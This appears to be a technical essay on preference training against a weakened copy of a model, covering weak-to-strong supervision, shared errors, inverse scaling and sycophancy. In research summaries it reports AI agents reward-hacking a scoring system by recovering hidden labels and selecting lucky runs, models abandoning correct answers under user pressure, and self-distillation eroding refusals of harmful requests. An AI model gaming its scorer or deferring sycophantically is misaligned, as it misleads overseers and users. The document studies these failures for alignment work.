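Researchers disagree about whether DPO learns mainly from the chosen answer or the rejected one. *Rethinking DPO* argues that it learns mainly from the rejected answer because the loss uses log-probabilities. Raising a token's probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69 to its log-probability, while lowering it from 1% to 0.01% subtracts 4.6. The model can therefore reduce the loss much more by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

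*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches the opposite conclusion through experiments. It used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt and trained Tülu 3's 8B model on different combinations of those answers.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

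Varying the chosen answer made a difference of 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while varying the rejected answer made a difference of 2.9. On school maths, each made a difference of little more than a point. The chosen answer therefore clearly has more effect on an AI judge's scores, but these results provide little evidence about correctness.

The two positions also apply to different data. In those experiments, other models had written most of the answers, so the student could learn something new from the chosen ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also finds that DPO nearly reduces to fine-tuning on the chosen answers when the current model writes the rejected ones, much as in SPIN. When a full model learns to prefer its own samples over a weakened copy's, the early signal comes from the rejected answers, so the handicap determines almost everything the model learns.

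Lee and colleagues' results on science questions lean slightly in the same direction. Using a wrong rejected solution instead of a right one added 0.5 points on average, and using a right chosen solution instead of a wrong one added 0.1.

### How to tell what the model learned

The earlier hedging example shows how sorting the pairs can separate the two explanations. The full model is right 80% of the time and hedges in half its answers, while the blunt copy is right 60% of the time and hedges in 5%. In 56% of pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. Ideal training on only those pairs, with exponent 1, would raise hedging to 95% and would not push accuracy up or down. If the same training used only the half of all pairs in which both answers hedge or neither does, accuracy would rise to 91% and hedging would not change.

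A developer can therefore repeat the training with one thing changed and see whether the gain in accuracy survives.

| Change | If the gain disappears | If the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the pairs | The direction of the difference matters, but the difference may be one of style | Preference training in general or the choice of checkpoint produces it |
| Keep only pairs that are equally correct | It came from ranking right answers above wrong ones | It comes from something other than the final answer |
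| Match length and style | It came from a side effect | It comes from the content |
| Use an unrelated handicap | The handicap's particular errors matter | Many kinds of disturbance would do |
| Test where the side effect can't help | It came from the side effect | The model has probably become more capable |

Reversing the pairs is the easiest of these, but it needs a control run that picks the preferred answer in each pair at random. That run measures what training does when there is nothing to learn, as the equal pairs did in the header experiment. The developer should also decide in advance which checkpoint to test.

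Matching works only if no cue is left. One way to check is to train a simple classifier to guess the chosen answer from its length, punctuation and stock phrases. If the classifier does better than chance, the model can use the same cues to tell the answers apart. In the hedging example, matching discards half of the pairs. It would discard almost all of them if the handicap changed the style of nearly every answer.

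Unrelated handicaps have given different results in different fields. In image generators, guidance was useless when the damage to the weak copy didn't match the main model's flaws, as the idea of compatible errors predicts. But in Negative Self-Distillation, a random Wikipedia article worked about as well as a tailored bad instruction as a handicap.

A sixth test, done before any training, measures how much of the signal falls on tokens that carry the content, such as digits and names, and how much falls on connectives and hedges. Pan and colleagues' style drift showed up this way. The average can mislead, since a few extreme tokens may dominate the updates, and some words that look like style, such as "wait", contribute to the reasoning. Setting the signal on style tokens to zero and training again is more informative. If accuracy rises as much as before, the improvement didn't depend on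 the signal from those tokens.

To apply the last row of the table, developers need to know what the side effect is. If it is longer deliberation, they should compare accuracy at equal answer lengths, or in a mode where the untrained model already deliberates. If the model has learned to please an AI judge, they should use questions with checkable answers.

Bias towards "yes" or "no" is harder to rule out. After training on VaPR, models answered "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, which asks the same questions about paired images, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score there rose from 12.7 to 14.5. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the gain to better perception. A model that always answered "no" would fail this test, but a mild shift towards "no" can raise the score without any improvement in perception. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for the image where it is right and 60% for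 the image where it is wrong, so it answers "yes" to both. Lowering the log-odds of "yes" by 0.9 for every question changes the probabilities to 62% and 38%, which makes both answers right. Testing whether the correct image gets the higher probability of "yes" avoids this problem, because a uniform shift can't change the order.

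## Can a weakened copy stand in for a human grader?

Some future answers may be too difficult for anyone to grade. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a million lines of complicated code, where people couldn't reliably judge whether the program is safe to run. A weakened copy seems to offer a way round this problem:

1. Nobody can grade the answers.
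2. The full model is better than its weakened copy.
3. Ranking the full model's answer above the copy's therefore gives a usable label, even if nobody has read either one.

If grading every answer is possible but too expensive, developers can grade a sample to check that the full model is better than the weakened copy on the questions they care about. When nobody can grade the answers, developers have to assume that the full model is better on these questions because it is better on questions with known answers. The accuracy gains described so far all come from tests that somebody could grade, so they don't show whether this assumption holds.

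The labels also carry less information as questions get harder. Suppose the full model solves 5% of a set of very hard problems and the copy solves 2%, with independent errors. Only the full model is right in 4.9% of pairs, and only the copy is right in 1.9%. In the other 93.2%, both are right or both are wrong. A difference in tone or length would still appear in most pairs.

### Imitating a weak model or moving away from it

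Burns and colleagues tested a different substitute for human graders. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model to imitate those labels. They then measured how far the large model got from the small model's score toward the score it would reach if trained on correct labels. If those scores were 60% and 90%, a large model that scored 75% would have recovered half of the gap.

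On language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But the large models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task closest to replacing a human grader.

The large model can beat its supervisor because it doesn't copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data it would learn to copy them and recover nothing. Training against a weak model uses the same mistakes in the opposite way:

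| Full model | Weak model | Imitating the weak model | Moving away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Teaches the error | Favours the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Teaches the right answer | Favours the error |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Strengthens the error | Has almost no effect |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a weak model is right where a stronger one is wrong. Across 15 tasks, the stronger models averaged 86.3% accuracy after training on correct labels. Adding the questions that only the weak supervisor got right would raise this to 89.2%. Training the stronger model to imitate the weak one can pass on some of the ability to answer those questions, while training it to move away from the weak one would tend to suppress that ability.

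They also found that imitation helped more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. Training against a weak model instead requires its mistakes to resemble the full model's, so a model that is good to imitate may be a poor one to train against.

More recently, AI agents have recovered much more of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% in five days. However, one of the agents' best methods gave no clear gain when the researchers tried it on a production model.

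The agents also found shortcuts. On a coding dataset, they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Wen and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which raises the score without solving the intended problem. Training against a weakened copy relies on the same shortcut, because its labels depend only on which model wrote each answer.

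### Deliberately bad models in alignment training

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combined imitation with rejected answers from deliberately bad models. The student was Llama-2 70B, and its teachers were three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model had a "negative" version, fine-tuned to behave badly. The student was trained with DPO to prefer the teachers' good answers to those of its own negative version. The teachers learned from the student in the same way, and the process ran for three rounds.

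A separate reward model scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The student averaged 49.4 after imitating the teachers and 67.9 after three rounds of MACPO. RLCD, which uses opposite prompts, reached 55.3. Human raters also preferred MACPO's answers to RLCD's.

In one control run, the rejected answers came from the teachers' negative versions instead of the student's own, and scores dropped substantially, as the idea of compatible errors predicts. Another control run was the closest to training a full model against its own weakened copy. Its chosen answers came from the student itself, and performance began to fall in the second round.

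MACPO still needs a grader, because its negative teachers learned to behave badly from labelled examples. The labels came from conversations that people could judge.

### Errors that both copies share

Training can't correct an error that both copies make equally often, and Goel and colleagues found that such errors may become more common as models improve. They measured similarity with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

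where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples from its own predictions. The other term, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement expected from unrelated models with the same average probability of being right. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, similarity rose with accuracy.

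This measure also rises when models become more confident. Suppose two identical models give the right option 40% and each of three wrong options 20% on every question. Both agreement terms are 0.28, so $\kappa$ is zero. If two identical models instead put all their probability on one option and are sometimes wrong, $\kappa$ is 1. Some of the measured rise could therefore come from increased confidence, although Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures.

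Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a measure that ignores confidence. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. This happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time among 349 models on another (13% by chance). More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers.

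Accurate models mostly fail on the hardest questions, and some of these have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. The results therefore don't prove that the models reason more alike. But if both models choose the same wrong answer, the pair provides no training signal about the error, whatever its cause.

A weakened copy is likely to share more errors with the full model than a different model would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined errors in rough numerical estimates. Across four datasets, errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Weakening the copy should lower this correlation, but a copy that keeps most of the full model's weights probably still makes many of the same errors.

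### Faults that grow with capability

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. If the weakened copy is a smaller model, training against it on such a task reinforces the full model's mistakes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example called hindsight neglect. A model has to judge from expected value whether a bet was worth taking, when the outcome suggests the opposite. The examples in the prompt are correctly labelled but misleading, and accuracy fell from about chance to below chance as models grew. TruthfulQA reported in 2021 that the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the DoLa experiments, however, the largest LLaMA model had the highest share of true and informative answers.

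Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models, but only on a minority of tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7% of benchmark problems and attributed it to the prompt rather than a lack of ability. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied models that read images and found it mainly in spatial reasoning across several images, visual perception and some science and maths tasks.

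The clearest recent case is forecasting. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the early, fast-growing part of a simulated epidemic and asked for a range of forecasts. More capable models extended the growth further and had larger errors when the epidemic receded. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62, compared with +0.61 when growth was linear before a similar drop.

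The same problem appeared with real data on COVID-19, measles and house prices, and the models tested included Claude Opus 4.6. In the Llama 3.1 family, increasing model size and post-training both made forecasts worse. Using a smaller model from the same family or an earlier checkpoint as the weakened copy could therefore make the problem worse.

A developer could easily miss this. In forecasts about a strategy game, more capable models answered yes-or-no questions better, but the same models made worse long-range numerical forecasts. Someone who graded only the yes-or-no answers would conclude that the full model was better.

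The evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, increases with model size or capability. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work in which larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), o3 gave up correct answers under pressure in 18% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13%, but sycophancy had no consistent link with capability across six models. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that among small models that read images, the larger ones were much less sycophantic.

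When problems are hard enough, the weaker model can become the less sycophantic one. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 accepted wrong hints on 8 of 100 hard maths problems, while GPT-3.5 accepted none. On easier questions, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic in 24–32% of cases. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to construct an argument for a wrong hint.

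When the weakened copy is an earlier checkpoint, its usefulness depends on which stage of training introduced the fault. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. When a user objected without giving a reason, base models, which had not been through post-training, mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave in more often. Training a finished assistant against its own base model would therefore tend to reward giving in. Every base model already deferred to claims in the original prompt, so training against it would correct that fault poorly.

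### Learning from rejected text

A model can learn text that appears only in rejected answers. Roger (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, using passwords of 16 tokens from an alphabet of 26. He used DPO to train a small model, Pythia-160M, to prefer random passwords to a fixed set of 2,560 whenever the prompt contained the word "regular". He then trained it to write 95% of the fixed set after the word "reverse".

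The other 5% had appeared only as rejected answers. After "reverse", the model still gave their tokens 13% more probability than guessing would, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as it would be by guessing, but still far too unlikely to appear in practice.

The effect was consistent across eight runs, but it disappeared without the two prompt words or when Roger didn't freeze half of the network during the DPO stage. The risk should be small when rejected answers come from a copy with no new information, because the full model could already have written them. It is greater when the answers contain secrets or dangerous instructions that the model didn't know.

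### Small changes that build up

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that harmless-looking self-training can remove a model's safety training. The experiments used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was the same model as the student, but with a short message added to its prompt, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student learned to match the teacher without seeing the message, then became the next teacher.

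When the teacher wrote the training answers, "Excellent" raised compliance with a separate set of harmful requests from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. Praise from a simulated user, who was told to accept refusals, also raised compliance, but the message "Do not help with my request" did not. The researchers chose checkpoints with high misalignment on validation questions, so these figures show how bad the problem can get rather than a typical result.

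They suggest that the message slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that repeated training amplifies the change. For example, if each round raised the odds of complying by 10%, a model that initially complied 1% of the time would comply 54% of the time after 50 rounds.

This experiment trains the model *towards* a copy of itself and uses no rejected answers, so it doesn't show that training against a weakened copy makes models unsafe. Moving away from the same copy might even strengthen refusals. But in both kinds of training, an irrelevant difference between two copies can build up when the comparison is repeated. Methods that update the weakened copy during training, such as PAPO, are probably more exposed to this risk than methods that keep it frozen.

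The choice of prompts also matters. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment, which is somewhat reassuring for training on ordinary maths problems. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for harmless prompts that would cause it, training on those prompts raised Qwen3-14B's compliance to 83%. Larger models were also more vulnerable. Safety can suffer even without repeated rounds, since jailbreak resistance fell after Delta Learning.

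### Using a small graded set

The best argument for using a weakened copy is that it doesn't have to replace the human grader completely. Developers can use the contrast between the model and its weakened copy as one training signal, and grade a small set of answers to decide when to trust that signal. RLCSD similarly combines the contrast with an answer key.

Burns and colleagues' results suggest that a few correct labels could be useful. When they used correct labels to decide when to stop training, their models recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks than at the end of training, and about 5 points more on chat preferences. They consider this cheating in their experiment, which was meant to do without correct labels, but a developer with a small graded set could use it to choose when to stop.

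The number of graded answers a developer needs depends on the size of the change. About 160 from each version of a model give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 91%. For the same chance of detecting a rise in a fault from 1% to 2% of answers, the developer needs about 2,300 from each. A small set can therefore confirm a large improvement but miss a rare, serious side effect, so developers should test separately for faults they have reason to expect, such as sycophancy or unsafe answers.

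Developers also need to set aside some graded answers for a final test. Wen and colleagues gave their agents unlimited attempts at the scoring system, and the agents used it to select lucky training runs and recover hidden labels. A developer who keeps adjusting a handicap to improve the score on the same graded answers risks a milder version of this problem.

A check that works on one kind of question may not work on another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accepted. Given one false and one true claim, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64–66% on new ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in either case.

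Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no grader. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.
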